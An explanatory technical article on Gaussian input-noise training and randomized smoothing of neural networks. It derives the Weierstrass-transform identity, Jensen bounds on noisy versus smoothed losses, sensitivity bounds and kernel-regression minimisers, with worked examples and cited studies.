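# Training neural networks with Gaussian input noise: smoothing, Jensen bounds on the loss, and sensitivity to perturbations

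## Noise in training and Gaussian averaging: the background

Training a neural network with Gaussian input noise means adding a random vector from a normal distribution to each training input while keeping the correct answer for that input the same. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as a list of class probabilities. Researchers first used the method to improve accuracy on data outside the training set, and more recently to make image classifiers harder to fool with tiny, deliberately chosen changes. Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron (1997), in *Noise Injection*, noted that experiments pointed to better generalisation but that a justification was still hard to find, partly because the average loss under noise is difficult to describe analytically.

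Noise training involves two different functions, the network that holds the weights and the average of that network over noise, and a claim can be true of one and false of the other. A common short explanation, that noise training trains a smoothed version of the network, is partly right but conflates the two.

### One training step

Training uses a fixed noise level σ. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, a typical choice is 0.25. Each training step goes as follows.

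1. Take an input x and its label y from the training set.
2. Draw a noise vector ε from N(0, σ²I), which means an independent normal random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ for each coordinate of x.
3. Run the network once on x + ε and compute the loss ℓ(f(x+ε), y), a number that grows as the output gets further from the original label.
4. Differentiate the loss with respect to the weights and move the weights a little in the direction that lowers it.

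Training draws new noise each time the same x comes up. Some methods use several noisy copies at once. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) first shift each example in a direction that worsens the classifier's prediction. They then make between one and eight copies of the shifted example, each with its own noise draw and the original label y.

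Keeping the label after adding noise is a substantive assumption, because the noise is large. In d dimensions a typical noise vector has length about σ√d. A 224 × 224 colour image has d = 150,528, so at σ = 0.25 the noise has length about 97, even though no single pixel moves very far. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that a high-dimensional Gaussian puts almost no mass near its centre, so at moderately high σ the sets of clean and noisy images hardly overlap. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a network trained only on clean images to classify noisy ones correctly, so Cohen et al. train at the same noise level they later use for prediction.

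### The network, its average and the loss

The base network f is the network whose weights the training step updates, evaluated once on an input with no averaging. The smoothed network is its average output over Gaussian noise:

f_σ(x) = E f(x+ε), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

E denotes the average over all draws of ε. The smoothed network f_σ has no weights of its own, so changing f also changes f_σ.

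The noisy loss is E ℓ(f(x+ε), y), the expected loss of the base network on perturbed inputs. Each training step takes a random sample of this loss, and training reduces it over many steps. The smoothed network's loss, ℓ(f_σ(x), y), instead averages the network's outputs over the noise before applying the loss function. Ordinary noise training does not compute this average, f_σ, at any step.

The order of averaging and taking the logarithm matters in practice. Salman and colleagues looked for inputs that fool a smoothed classifier, using the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. They maximised the loss of the average probability. They warned against maximising the average of the losses, which looks similar, because Cohen and colleagues had found such attacks ineffective.

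Evaluating f_σ also takes a lot of computation. A deep network's Gaussian average generally has no usable formula, so in practice it is estimated by running f on many noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image to certify predictions on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which took 110 seconds per image. Predicting with such an average at test time is called randomized smoothing. In their version, f outputs a single class for each copy and the votes are counted, whereas Salman and colleagues average class probabilities. Someone who trains with noise and then deploys the network in the ordinary way runs f only once, on a clean input.

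### The Weierstrass transform and the flow of heat

Written as an integral, the smoothed network is

f_σ(x) = ∫ f(x+u) k_σ(u) du, where k_σ(u) = (2πσ²)^(−d/2) exp(−‖u‖²/2σ²)

is the Gaussian density. Substituting z = x + u gives ∫ f(z) k_σ(x−z) dz, the convolution of f with a Gaussian. Blondel and Roulet (2024), in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, treat the two integrals as two views of one operation: a weighted average of the values of f around x, with nearby points counting for more, or the injection of noise into the input.

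This operation is the Weierstrass transform. In machine learning, the name usually applies to any σ, as in Mobahi's *Closed Form for Some Gaussian Convolutions* (2016), but the classical definition fixes the variance at 2. Prudnikov's *Gauss transform* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics starts from a one-dimensional family of kernels proportional to exp(−u²/ζ) and reserves Weierstrass's name for ζ = 4, which corresponds to σ² = 2 in exp(−u²/2σ²).

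The 2 in the classical transform comes from the heat equation, ∂u/∂t = Δu, which describes how a temperature u spreads through a material. The Laplacian Δ is the sum of the second derivatives in each coordinate, and it is positive where a point is colder than its surroundings. If the initial temperature is f, the temperature at time t is the convolution of f with a Gaussian whose exponent is −‖x−y‖²/4t (Kerman, *Gauss kernel*). Matching exponents gives 4t = 2σ², so smoothing at noise level σ is the same as letting heat flow for time t = σ²/2. The classical transform is the case t = 1, where the variance is 2. *Deterministic Gaussian Averaged Neural Networks* (Campbell, Finlay and Oberman, 2020) instead puts the factor σ²/2 into the equation as the speed of diffusion and solves it up to time 1, which gives the same function.

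Gaussian averaging smooths a network's output much as heat flow smooths temperature. A narrow hot spike cools almost at once, while a broad warm region lasts. Likewise, averaging with a small σ removes narrow wiggles from the output but barely changes its large-scale shape.

When a function is smoothed twice, the variances add. In the heat picture, heat that flows for time t₁ and then for time t₂ has flowed for t₁ + t₂, and time is proportional to variance. Smoothing at σ = 0.3 and then at σ = 0.4 is therefore the same as smoothing once at σ = 0.5, because 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. Equivalently, the sum of two independent Gaussian vectors is Gaussian, and its variance is the sum of theirs.

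### Four worked examples

In one dimension a few transforms come out by hand, and between them they show most of what smoothing can do.

Expanding the square gives E(x+ε)² = x² + 2x·E ε + E ε². The middle term vanishes because the noise has mean zero, and the last term is the variance σ², so x² becomes x² + σ². The curve moves up by a constant, and its slope at every point stays the same.

Let h be the step function, equal to 1 for x ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, like a classifier with a hard boundary at zero. Its average under zero-mean Gaussian noise ε with standard deviation σ is the probability that x + ε ≥ 0, which is Φ(x/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Averaging turns the jump into an S-shaped curve that equals 0.5 at the boundary and 0.84 at a distance σ beyond it. The curve is steepest at the boundary, where its slope is 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.4/σ.

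**The ReLU.** The rectified linear unit, max(0, x), is the most familiar nonlinear building block of modern networks. Only noise with ε > −x contributes to its average. Integrating x + ε over that range gives

xΦ(x/σ) + σφ(x/σ),

where φ is the standard normal density. The kink at zero becomes a smooth ramp of height about 0.4σ. At x = −2σ the ramp has already dropped to about 0.008σ, and at x = 2σ it lies above the original line by the same small amount. The slope of the ramp is Φ(x/σ), the smoothed step, just as the slope of the original ReLU is the step.

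By the addition formula, sin(ωx + ωε) = sin(ωx)cos(ωε) + cos(ωx)sin(ωε). The second term averages to zero by symmetry, and the average of cos(ωε) is exp(−σ²ω²/2). Averaging over the noise therefore multiplies the amplitude of sin(ωx) by exp(−σ²ω²/2) and leaves its frequency unchanged. At σ = 0.5, the amplitude falls to 88% of its original value for ω = 1 and to less than 0.001% for ω = 10.

These formulas carry over to a single neuron with many inputs. If a neuron applies a ReLU to w·x + b, input noise at level σ reaches the ReLU as one-dimensional Gaussian noise at level σ‖w‖, and the smooth ramp applies with that width. A two-layer network is a weighted sum of such neurons, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so its smoothed version also has an exact formula. *Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian Input Masking* (2026) uses the same ramp for noise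 that multiplies the inputs, in which case the width depends on x as well as on w. In deeper networks, the noise is no longer Gaussian after the first ReLU, so replacing every ReLU with a ramp does not in general give f_σ. The smoothed version of tanh has no closed form even for a single neuron, and Mobahi (2016), in *Training Recurrent Neural Networks by Diffusion*, uses the approximation tanh(x/√(1+πσ²/2)).

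### Convexity, Jensen's inequality and the Lipschitz constant

A function g is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph. The square and the ReLU are convex, but the sine wave and the step function are not. The cross-entropy loss, −log p, is also convex as a function of the probability p of the correct class.

Jensen's inequality is the same statement for averages. If g is convex and Z is a random quantity, then

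g(E Z) ≤ E g(Z).

Suppose a network gives the correct class probability 0.9 under one draw of noise and 0.1 under another, equally likely draw. The average probability is 0.5, and the loss at that average is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69 (with natural logarithms). The losses for the two draws are about 0.11 and 2.30, which average to 1.20, so averaging the probabilities first gives a smaller loss. With the whole Gaussian in place of the two draws, this becomes the bound that the smoothed network's loss is at most the average loss under noise.

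In that example, the loss is convex as a function of the network's output, but the network can be arbitrarily irregular in x. If f itself is convex in its input, smoothing never lowers it at any point, as Yu (2020) states in *Randomized smoothing*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Waterloo. Smoothing therefore raised the square and the ReLU, which are convex, but it lowered the sine wave at its peaks and raised it at its troughs.

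The Lipschitz constant measures sensitivity. It is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs, with distance between inputs in the Euclidean or ℓ2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared coordinate differences). For a smooth function of one variable it is the steepest slope. A function with L = 3 can change by at most 0.3 when its input moves by 0.1. The ReLU has L = 1 and sin(ωx) has L = ω. The step has no finite constant, since it jumps by 1 over an arbitrarily short distance.

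Yu also states that smoothing never increases the Lipschitz constant L. If the same noise ε is added to both x and x′, each difference f(x+ε) − f(x′+ε) has size at most L‖x − x′‖, and so does the average of those differences. Smoothing often lowers the constant substantially. The step goes from no finite constant to about 0.4/σ, and the sine wave's constant falls from ω to ω·exp(−σ²ω²/2), which is at most about 0.61/σ for any ω. But the smoothed ReLU still has slope 1 far to the right, and the smoothed square, x² + σ², is still arbitrarily steep far from zero. Unlike these two functions, the step and the sine wave have bounded outputs, which make general Lipschitz bounds on smoothed functions possible.

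### Kinds of evidence

Exact identities and inequalities, including Jensen's, hold at every noise level and for every network whose averages exist. They determine how the noisy loss relates to the smoothed network's loss, but not which weights a training run will reach.

Small-noise approximations replace the loss at x + ε by the first terms of a Taylor series around x. They turn the noise into a penalty on the network's slopes, which is easier to interpret, but they can fail when σ is not small. Grandvalet and colleagues used the heat-flow connection to show that the accuracy of these approximations depends on how smooth the network is globally, which is a real restriction for noise vectors of length 97.

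Worst-case theorems cover every perturbation up to a given length, including the one an adversary would choose. Cohen and colleagues contrast such proofs with defences that had only withstood known attacks, many of which were later broken by stronger ones. Their theorem makes no assumptions about the base classifier, so it applies to networks of any size, but its guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier. They report a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet against perturbations of length below 0.5. This figure is for the Gaussian vote, and a user can infer little from it about a single run of the base network.

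Controlled experiments compare otherwise identical networks trained with and without noise. They provide the most direct evidence about the base network, though a network that withstands every attack tested may still fail against an untested one.

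## Exact results: what training with Gaussian input noise minimises

Fix a label y and write g(z) = ℓ(f(z), y) for the loss of the base network at an input z. This composite function turns an input directly into a loss. The noisy loss at x is the Gaussian average of g around x, which is by definition the Weierstrass transform of g:

E ℓ(f(x+ε), y) = E g(x+ε) = g_σ(x).

The identity is exact. When Grandvalet and colleagues connected noise injection to the heat kernel, they meant that the kernel acts on the cost function, so the loss plays the role of the temperature that spreads. If the network makes large errors in a region near x, they raise the objective at x, even if the network is correct at x.

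A linear model shows how far the noisy loss can be from the smoothed network's loss, ℓ(f_σ(x), y). Take f(x) = θx with one input and the squared loss. Averaging over zero-mean noise leaves a linear function unchanged, so f_σ = f. The noisy loss is nevertheless

E (θx + θε − y)² = (θx − y)² + σ²θ².

Suppose the inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and the correct label is always y = x. Ordinary training of a linear network θx finds θ = 1. Training with noise at σ = 0.5 minimises (θ − 1)² + 0.25θ², which gives θ = 0.8. Smoothing leaves a linear network unchanged, so the difference must come from smoothing the loss.

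### When the two losses agree

The two losses agree if the loss is affine in the output (a constant plus a multiple of the output), because averaging an affine loss over the noise gives the same result as applying it to the average output. One example is 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class, which is the error rate of a classifier that picks its answer at random according to its own probabilities. Another is the hinge loss max(0, 1 − yf) for labels y = ±1, if the network's output f always stays between −1 and 1. Squared loss and cross-entropy, the usual choices, are not affine.

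They also agree if the output does not vary under the noise. A Gaussian has positive density everywhere, so this requires the output to be the same over the whole input space, not just near x. With squared loss, exact agreement at a single training point therefore forces a continuous network to be constant. Approximate agreement is much easier to get, since the output only has to be nearly constant over the inputs the noise is likely to reach.

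So training with noise is exactly equivalent to training a smoothed function if that function is the composite loss. If the function is the network, the equivalence is exact for affine losses, but squared loss adds the variance of the network's output under noise. The noise can also be interpreted as smoothing the training labels, and this interpretation describes most explicitly what an ideal network would learn.

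### One unit with a closed form

A single smooth unit shows how averaging affects a network's sensitivity. In *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, Reed, Marks and Oh (1992) studied units with output Φ(w·x + b), where Φ is again the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Φ has nearly the same S-shape as the logistic function that most networks used at the time, but unlike the logistic function, it keeps its form under Gaussian averaging.

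The shortest derivation uses a second random variable. Let Z be a standard normal number independent of ε. Then Φ(u) is the probability that Z ≤ u, so

E Φ(w·x + b + w·ε) = P(Z − w·ε ≤ w·x + b).

The difference Z − w·ε is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 + σ²‖w‖². Dividing by its standard deviation gives

E Φ(w·x + b + w·ε) = Φ((w·x + b)/√(1+σ²‖w‖²)).

The smoothed unit is the same unit with a lower gain, where the gain ‖w‖ sets how sharply the output rises along the direction of w. With ‖w‖ = 20 and σ = 0.5, the square root is √101 ≈ 10.05, so the gain falls from 20 to about 1.99 and the steepest slope of the output falls from about 8.0 to 0.79. A gain of 1 would fall only to 0.89. The smoothed gain stays below 1/σ, which is 2 here, however large the original gain. The boundary w·x + b = 0 doesn't move, because the bias shrinks by the same factor as the weights.

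As with ReLU units, the formula extends to a network with one hidden layer and a linear output, where rescaling every hidden unit gives the exact average. Reed and colleagues checked this on a network with two inputs and three hidden units at σ = 0.1. They averaged 2,000 noisy samples at each point of a 64 × 64 grid and found a root-mean-square difference of 0.0145 from the formula. The averaging took about 20 hours on a 1992 personal computer, while the formula took a few seconds. Reed and Marks (1999) point out in *Effects of Training with Noisy Inputs* that a similar rule holds for radial basis networks, whose hidden units are Gaussian bumps: the noise variance adds to the variance of each bump. Neither rule is exact for deeper networks or for a nonlinear output.

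The 1992 paper also concludes that gain scaling gives the benefits of noise training without the computation that averaging requires. Gain scaling reproduces the average output exactly, but training the rescaled network is not equivalent to noise training, because it minimises the loss of f_σ rather than the base network's average loss under noise. For example, at a point on the boundary of the unit with ‖w‖ = 20, if the label is 0.5, the smoothed unit outputs exactly 0.5 and has zero loss. Under noise at σ = 0.5, the base unit's output is close to 0 or 1 most of the time, and its noisy squared loss is about 0.23. Noise training would push this unit's weights towards smaller values, whereas training the rescaled network would leave them unchanged.

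### A changed activation plus a penalty

The missing term can be written down for a network whose hidden layer stays fixed. Let s(x) be the vector of hidden-unit outputs and a the vector of output weights, so that f(x) = a·s(x), and let training change only a. An average square is the square of the average plus the variance, so the noisy squared loss is exactly

(a·s_σ(x) − y)² + aᵀC(x)a,

where s_σ(x) is the vector of smoothed hidden units and C(x) is the covariance matrix of s(x+ε) over the noise. The first term is ordinary, noiseless training of a network with a smoother activation function (the nonlinearity that each hidden unit applies). The second is a weighted ridge penalty. A plain ridge penalty charges every output weight at the same rate for its square, while this one charges most for combinations of hidden units whose joint output fluctuates most under noise.

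C(x) is different at every training input, which makes the penalty hard to analyse. Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, found a much simpler equivalent for large random-feature models, whose hidden weights are random and fixed. Training these models with noise gives the same training and test errors as training them without noise but with a changed activation and one weighted ridge penalty. Three moment conditions determine which activations work, and the Gaussian-smoothed activation satisfies them.

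The paper's assumptions are fairly strong. The inputs are Gaussian, and the input dimension, the number of features and the number of examples all go to infinity in fixed proportion. The number of noisy copies of each example also goes to infinity. The proof relies on a conjecture that replacing the nonlinear features with Gaussian ones with matching correlations does not change the errors, which the paper does not prove. Real images are not Gaussian and real networks train their hidden layers, so I read this result as a precise account of a simplified model. Of these assumptions, the finite identity above needs only a fixed hidden layer.

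*Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian Input Masking* derives a similar form for networks whose hidden layer is trained, with the output weights fixed at ±1 before scaling. The noise is multiplicative, with mean 1 and standard deviation κ. The expected squared loss splits into the loss of a network with a smoothed ReLU, a penalty proportional to κ², and a remainder. The smoothed ReLU in this theorem keeps only the first term of the exact ramp, and the effect of the omitted part is included in the remainder. In the worst case, the bound on the remainder shrinks only in proportion to κ, and it grows with the width of the network and the number of examples. The bound is much tighter when no hidden unit is close to its kink at any training input. For sufficiently wide networks and small κ, the paper also proves that gradient descent on the masked inputs reduces the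 clean loss geometrically to a floor that is lower for smaller κ.

### Smoothing the labels: kernel regression

Averaging the smoothed composite loss over a training set gives the same integral as averaging the unsmoothed loss over blurred data, made by replacing each training input with a Gaussian distribution centred on it, with the same label. *Robustly Learning Monotone Generalized Linear Models via Data Augmentation* (2025) takes this second view of a close variant, which shrinks each input to ρx before adding Gaussian noise with variance 1 − ρ². Averaging over this noise applies the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck semigroup, which is related to the Weierstrass transform but leaves the distribution of standard Gaussian data unchanged. The paper uses it to make the loss landscape more regular.

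The blurred-data view yields the minimiser of the noisy squared loss over all functions. Suppose the training set is (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), and let h be any function at all, free of the limits of a particular architecture. Substituting z = xᵢ + ε, its average noisy loss is

(1/n) Σᵢ ∫ (h(z) − yᵢ)² k_σ(z − xᵢ) dz,

where k_σ is the Gaussian density. The value of h at one z does not constrain its value at another, so the integrand can be minimised separately at each z. Setting the derivative with respect to h(z) to zero gives Σᵢ k_σ(z − xᵢ)(h(z) − yᵢ) = 0, and therefore

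h*(z) = Σᵢ yᵢ k_σ(z − xᵢ) / Σⱼ k_σ(z − xⱼ).

The minimiser is a weighted average of the training labels, with Gaussian weights centred on the training points. Statisticians know it as Nadaraya–Watson kernel regression, after two 1964 papers. The denominator is never zero, so the minimiser is unique except on a set of measure zero. Cross-entropy gives the same weights, and the optimal probability of a class at z is the weighted share of training points with that label.

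Researchers derived this result in the early 1990s, when input noise was usually called jitter. Koistinen and Holmstrom, in *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training with Noise*, derived the formula and showed that adding suitable zero-mean noise to the labels as well does not change it. Reed and Marks interpret the weight on label yᵢ as the probability, given a noisy input z, that z came from training point xᵢ. With this interpretation, the formula is a case of the general fact that the best prediction under squared loss is the average label given the input. Bishop (1995) also uses this fact in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, though the title refers to a different result, that small noise acts like a gradient penalty.

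Two training points on a line are enough to see the effect. Put label 0 at x = 0 and label 1 at x = 1. The formula reduces to

h*(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−(z − ½)/σ²)),

a logistic curve centred halfway between the points, which becomes steeper as σ shrinks. At σ = 0.5 it equals 0.12 at the first training point and 0.88 at the second. The ideal function does not fit its own training labels exactly, because a noisy input near 1 sometimes comes from the point at 0.

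This differs from smoothing a network trained without noise. A nearest-neighbour rule on the same two points jumps from 0 to 1 at z = ½, and Gaussian averaging turns the jump into Φ((z − ½)/σ). At σ = 0.5, the smoothed rule equals 0.84 at the second point, compared with 0.88 for h*. Convolution acts on a function that already has a value everywhere, whereas the kernel formula starts from isolated labels and divides by the local density of training points. Reed and Marks show that the two operations give nearly the same result when the training inputs cover the space evenly and the noise is small compared with the space. They also compare the kernel formula with the convolution of just the labelled points, for 14 points in the plane with labels ±1. The decision boundaries match exactly because the two functions differ only by the positive denominator.

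The minimiser h* describes an ideal base network, evaluated once on a clean input. Averaging h* over noise would smooth the labels a second time. The smoothed network's loss has different minimisers. If the training inputs are distinct, infinitely many functions h have an average h_σ that passes exactly through every label, so they all reach zero squared loss, however wildly they vary between the training points.

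A real network cannot represent every function, and training stops before the minimum, so the network may not reach h*. This can make it more or less accurate than h*. In one of Koistinen and Holmstrom's simulations, the task was to recover a sine wave from 40 noisy examples. The mean squared distance from the true curve was 0.022 for an ordinary network, 0.010 for a network trained on jittered data and 0.0045 for kernel regression. In a four-dimensional classification task with 44 examples, the network trained with jitter did better than kernel regression. Error rates were 28.1% for the ordinary network, 18.9% with jitter and 20.1% for kernel regression with its noise level chosen in the same way. The lowest possible error rate was 11.6%.

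The gap should matter more for images. If two training images are 10σ apart, then at a noisy copy of one, the other typically has a relative weight of around e⁻⁵⁰. On noisy copies of well-separated images, h* therefore returns almost exactly the label of the nearest training image. A network that behaved like this would be a nearest-neighbour classifier, so any better performance on new images has to come from the architecture and the training procedure.

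With diffusion models, a trained network can be compared directly with its exact minimiser. These models generate images by removing noise step by step, and their training minimises the squared error between the network's output on a noisy image and the clean original. The best possible output is the same Gaussian-weighted average, with the training images in place of the labels. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (Dodson, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares this formula with a network trained on 1,000 small photographs, using noisy versions of new photographs as inputs to both. An output counted as memorised if it was less than a third as far from the closest training image as from the second closest. At noise levels below 0.3, nearly 100% of the exact minimiser's outputs were memorised. For the trained network, the rate peaked at about 26%, at noise levels between roughly 1 and 5, and fell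 to almost zero at very small noise levels. The task is denoising rather than classification, but the objective has the same form, and a network with plenty of capacity for 1,000 images still ended up far from the minimiser.

### Noise as distortion, and how to undo it

When the noise is a nuisance rather than a choice made to improve the network, the same identity describes an error. *Learning with Locally Private Examples by Inverse Weierstrass Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Dufraiche, Mangold and colleagues, 2026) studies local differential privacy, in which people randomise their own data before releasing it, so that nobody else ever holds the true record. Each person adds Gaussian noise to their features and flips their yes-or-no label with some probability. At a strict but ordinary privacy setting, the paper's formula makes σ almost ten times the length of the longest feature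 vector.

The learner wants the model that minimises the clean loss, but only has noisy records. Averaged over the noise, the loss on those records is the Weierstrass transform of the clean loss (with a further correction for flipped labels), and its minimiser is in general a different model. More data cannot fix this, because the average itself is wrong. For sufficiently regular losses, Dufraiche and colleagues write the distortion as a series:

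g_σ = g + (σ²/2)Δg + (σ⁴/8)Δ²g + …,

where Δ is the Laplacian and the k-th term is σ²ᵏΔᵏg/(2ᵏk!). Keeping only the first correction gives the small-noise approximation that Bishop used. The full series is exact, and for some losses it has a simple sum. With the exponential loss exp(−yθ·x) of a linear model and labels left unflipped, the noise multiplies the loss by exp(σ²‖θ‖²/2). Taking logarithms turns that factor into a ridge penalty of σ²‖θ‖²/2.

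Alternating the signs of the series inverts the transform. The learner computes this inverse of the loss at each noisy record, and its average over the noise is the clean loss at the original record. The paper's method, inverse Weierstrass private SGD, runs stochastic gradient descent on this corrected loss. For squared loss, the correction subtracts a ridge penalty. In the earlier one-dimensional example, noise training minimised (θ − 1)² + 0.25θ² and found a slope of 0.8. Subtracting 0.25θ² restores the slope of 1.

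I think this is the clearest evidence that noise training does not inherently lead to better models. The term σ²θ² is useful regularisation when it keeps a flexible network from fitting chance patterns in a small training set, but the same term is bias when the aim is to recover the clean-data minimiser from a very large number of records.

The experiments fit this account. Dufraiche and colleagues trained linear classifiers on US census records to predict income and health insurance coverage, with around 670,000 and 880,000 rows. Standard training on the privatised records levelled off at a visibly higher loss than training on the real ones. The corrected method came close to the real-data result, and averaging its models over many draws of the noise removed the remaining gap, so that gap was due to variance rather than bias. In theory, for strongly convex and smooth problems, the expected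 squared distance to the clean minimiser shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of records.

The variance comes from running heat flow backwards. To restore sin(10x) after smoothing at σ = 0.5, the inverse has to multiply its amplitude by about 270,000, and it multiplies any sampling error at that frequency by the same factor. The method also needs a loss that is infinitely differentiable in the input, with Laplacians that do not grow too fast. Linear models with squared or exponential loss meet these conditions, but ReLU networks do not because they have kinks. The composite-loss identity still holds exactly for a ReLU network, but this series cannot be used to undo the smoothing.

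## Jensen's inequality: why the noisy loss bounds the smoothed network's loss

For squared loss and cross-entropy, the noisy loss and the smoothed network's loss generally differ, and the difference always has the same sign. If the loss is convex in the network's output, then

E ℓ(f(x+ε), y) ≥ ℓ(f_σ(x), y)

for every input x, every label y and every noise level.

To prove this, fix y and write u₀ = f_σ(x) for the average output. A convex function never goes below a suitable straight line (or plane, if there are several outputs) that touches its graph at u₀. So there is a slope s with

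ℓ(u, y) ≥ ℓ(u₀, y) + s·(u − u₀) for every u.

We set u = f(x+ε) and average both sides over the noise. Since u₀ is the average of f(x+ε), the term with s averages to zero, which leaves the bound.

The proof works for any noise distribution and for discontinuous networks, as long as the averages exist. The loss must be convex in the network's output, but it doesn't need to be convex in the weights, so the result applies to deep networks, whose loss is not convex in the weights. The inequality still holds when summed over a training set. For example, if the average noisy loss on some examples is 0.3, the smoothed network's average loss on those examples is at most 0.3.

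The same argument covers other random changes to the input. Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, apply it to groups of transformations such as rotations. They assume that the transformed data have the same distribution as the original data, so a network's expected loss is the same on both. Averaging the outputs then never increases the expected loss on the original data. Gaussian noise doesn't satisfy this assumption, because noisy photographs are not distributed like clean ones. The smoothed network's loss is still at most the base network's expected loss on noisy inputs, but it can exceed the base network's loss on clean inputs. For example, if the correct label is always x² and f(x) = x², the base network makes no errors, while f_σ(x) = x² + σ² has a squared loss of σ⁴ everywhere.

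### Squared loss: the gap is a variance

For squared loss, the Jensen gap is exactly the extra term noted earlier, the variance of the base network's output under noise. To derive it, split the error into two parts:

f(x+ε) − y = [f(x+ε) − f_σ(x)] + [f_σ(x) − y].

The first bracket averages to zero and the second does not depend on the noise. When the sum is squared and averaged, the cross term therefore vanishes, which leaves

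E (f(x+ε) − y)² = (f_σ(x) − y)² + Var f(x+ε).

The label appears only in the first term. With several outputs, the variances add up.

Other losses weight the variance by their curvature. If the output is a single number and the loss is twice differentiable, Taylor's theorem gives the gap as

½ E[ℓ″(ζ) (f(x+ε) − f_σ(x))²],

where ζ lies somewhere between f_σ(x) and f(x+ε). For squared loss ℓ″ = 2, and the formula reduces to the variance. *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation* (2018) derives this expression for linear models on fixed features and for any random transformation of the input.

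An experiment in the same paper suggests that the variance term can matter more than the averaging. When the training objective used only averaged features, LeNet, a small convolutional network, behaved almost as if it had been trained without augmentation. The experiment used rotations, crops and blurs rather than Gaussian noise, so it does not show how much the variance term contributes in noise training.

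### Cross-entropy: averaging probabilities or logits

A classifier's last layer produces one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p_c = exp(z_c)/Σₖ exp(z_k). Either the logits or the probabilities can be treated as the network's output, so there are two smoothed networks. The noisy cross-entropy is an upper bound on the loss of both. *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* (Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues, 2021) proves this for data augmentation in general.

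For averaged probabilities, the proof needs only the convexity of −log:

−log E p_y(x+ε) ≤ E[−log p_y(x+ε)].

For averaged logits, write the cross-entropy as log Σ_c exp(z_c) − z_y. The second term is linear. The second derivative of the first term in a direction v is

Σ_c p_c v_c² − (Σ_c p_c v_c)²,

which is the variance of v_c when class c comes up with probability p_c. A variance is never negative, so the loss is convex in the logits, and Jensen's inequality applies to their average as well.

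Neither average always gives the lower loss. The table takes a two-class network and two equally likely noise draws.

| Correct-class probability on the two draws | Noisy loss | Loss of averaged probabilities | Loss of averaged logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.6 | 0.260 | 0.229 (probability 0.795) | 0.079 (probability 0.924) |
| 0.01 and 0.4 | 2.761 | 1.585 (probability 0.205) | 2.579 (probability 0.076) |

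Both rows describe the same pair of predictions, but with opposite labels. Averaging logits gives more weight to the confident prediction, which helps when that prediction is right and hurts when it is wrong. Nabarro and colleagues give a more extreme example, with logits (10, −10) on one draw and (−1, 1) on the other. The two draws favour different classes, but averaging their logits gives (4.5, −4.5), a probability above 0.999 for the first class. Averaging their probabilities gives only about 0.56.

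For averaged logits, the gap is 0.18 in both rows. This is no coincidence. The term z_y is linear and cancels, so the gap is

E log Σ_c exp(z_c(x+ε)) − log Σ_c exp(E z_c(x+ε)),

and the label has dropped out. For averaged probabilities, the gap does depend on the label: it is 0.03 in the first row and 1.18 in the second.

In a linear classifier, averaging leaves the logits unchanged, so the noisy loss is the clean loss plus a penalty that does not involve the labels. Wager, Wang and Liang prove this for generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression, in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013). The label with the lowest noisy loss is therefore also the one with the lowest clean loss, which justifies predicting from clean inputs after training on noisy ones. They also used the result to estimate the penalty from unlabelled documents, which improved text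 classifiers trained with dropout, a different kind of noise that sets random features to zero. In a deep network the logits are not linear in the input, so the clean and smoothed losses differ and this justification does not hold.

### A floor on the smoothed probability

The bound for averaged probabilities also gives a guarantee about individual predictions. Suppose the noisy cross-entropy at x is L. Then −log E p_y(x+ε) ≤ L, and exponentiating gives

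E p_y(x+ε) ≥ exp(−L).

The smoothed probability of the correct class is at least 0.905 when the noisy loss L at x is 0.1, and at least 0.607 when L is 0.5. If L is below log 2 ≈ 0.693, the correct class has more than half of the average probability, so a classifier that picks the class with the highest average probability classifies x correctly. The same lower bound holds for the correct-class probability computed from averaged logits, because L is also an upper bound on their loss.

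The average loss over a set of examples limits how many can fail this test. If the average noisy loss is 0.2, at most 0.2/0.693 ≈ 29% of the examples can have a loss of log 2 or more, so the smoothed classifier is right on at least 71% of the set. This applies only to the examples on which the loss was measured, so a low training loss does not guarantee the same accuracy on new data.

### From cross-entropy to the vote

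In an appendix, Cohen and colleagues use Jensen's inequality to explain why ordinary training with noise suits their classifier, which counts votes instead of averaging probabilities. Their argument has four steps.

1. The base classifier picks the class with the highest score, argmax_c f_c(x). The goal is to maximise Σᵢ log P(argmax_c f_c(xᵢ+ε) = cᵢ), where cᵢ is the correct class of training example xᵢ. This is the log-probability of classifying a noisy copy correctly, summed over the training set.
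2. A probability is the average of an indicator, which equals 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise. The goal is therefore exactly Σᵢ log E 1[argmax_c f_c(xᵢ+ε) = cᵢ].
3. The softmax probability of the correct class replaces the indicator, which gives Σᵢ log E p_{cᵢ}(xᵢ+ε). **This step is approximate.**
4. By Jensen's inequality, this sum is at least Σᵢ E log p_{cᵢ}(xᵢ+ε), which is minus the noisy cross-entropy. This step is exact.

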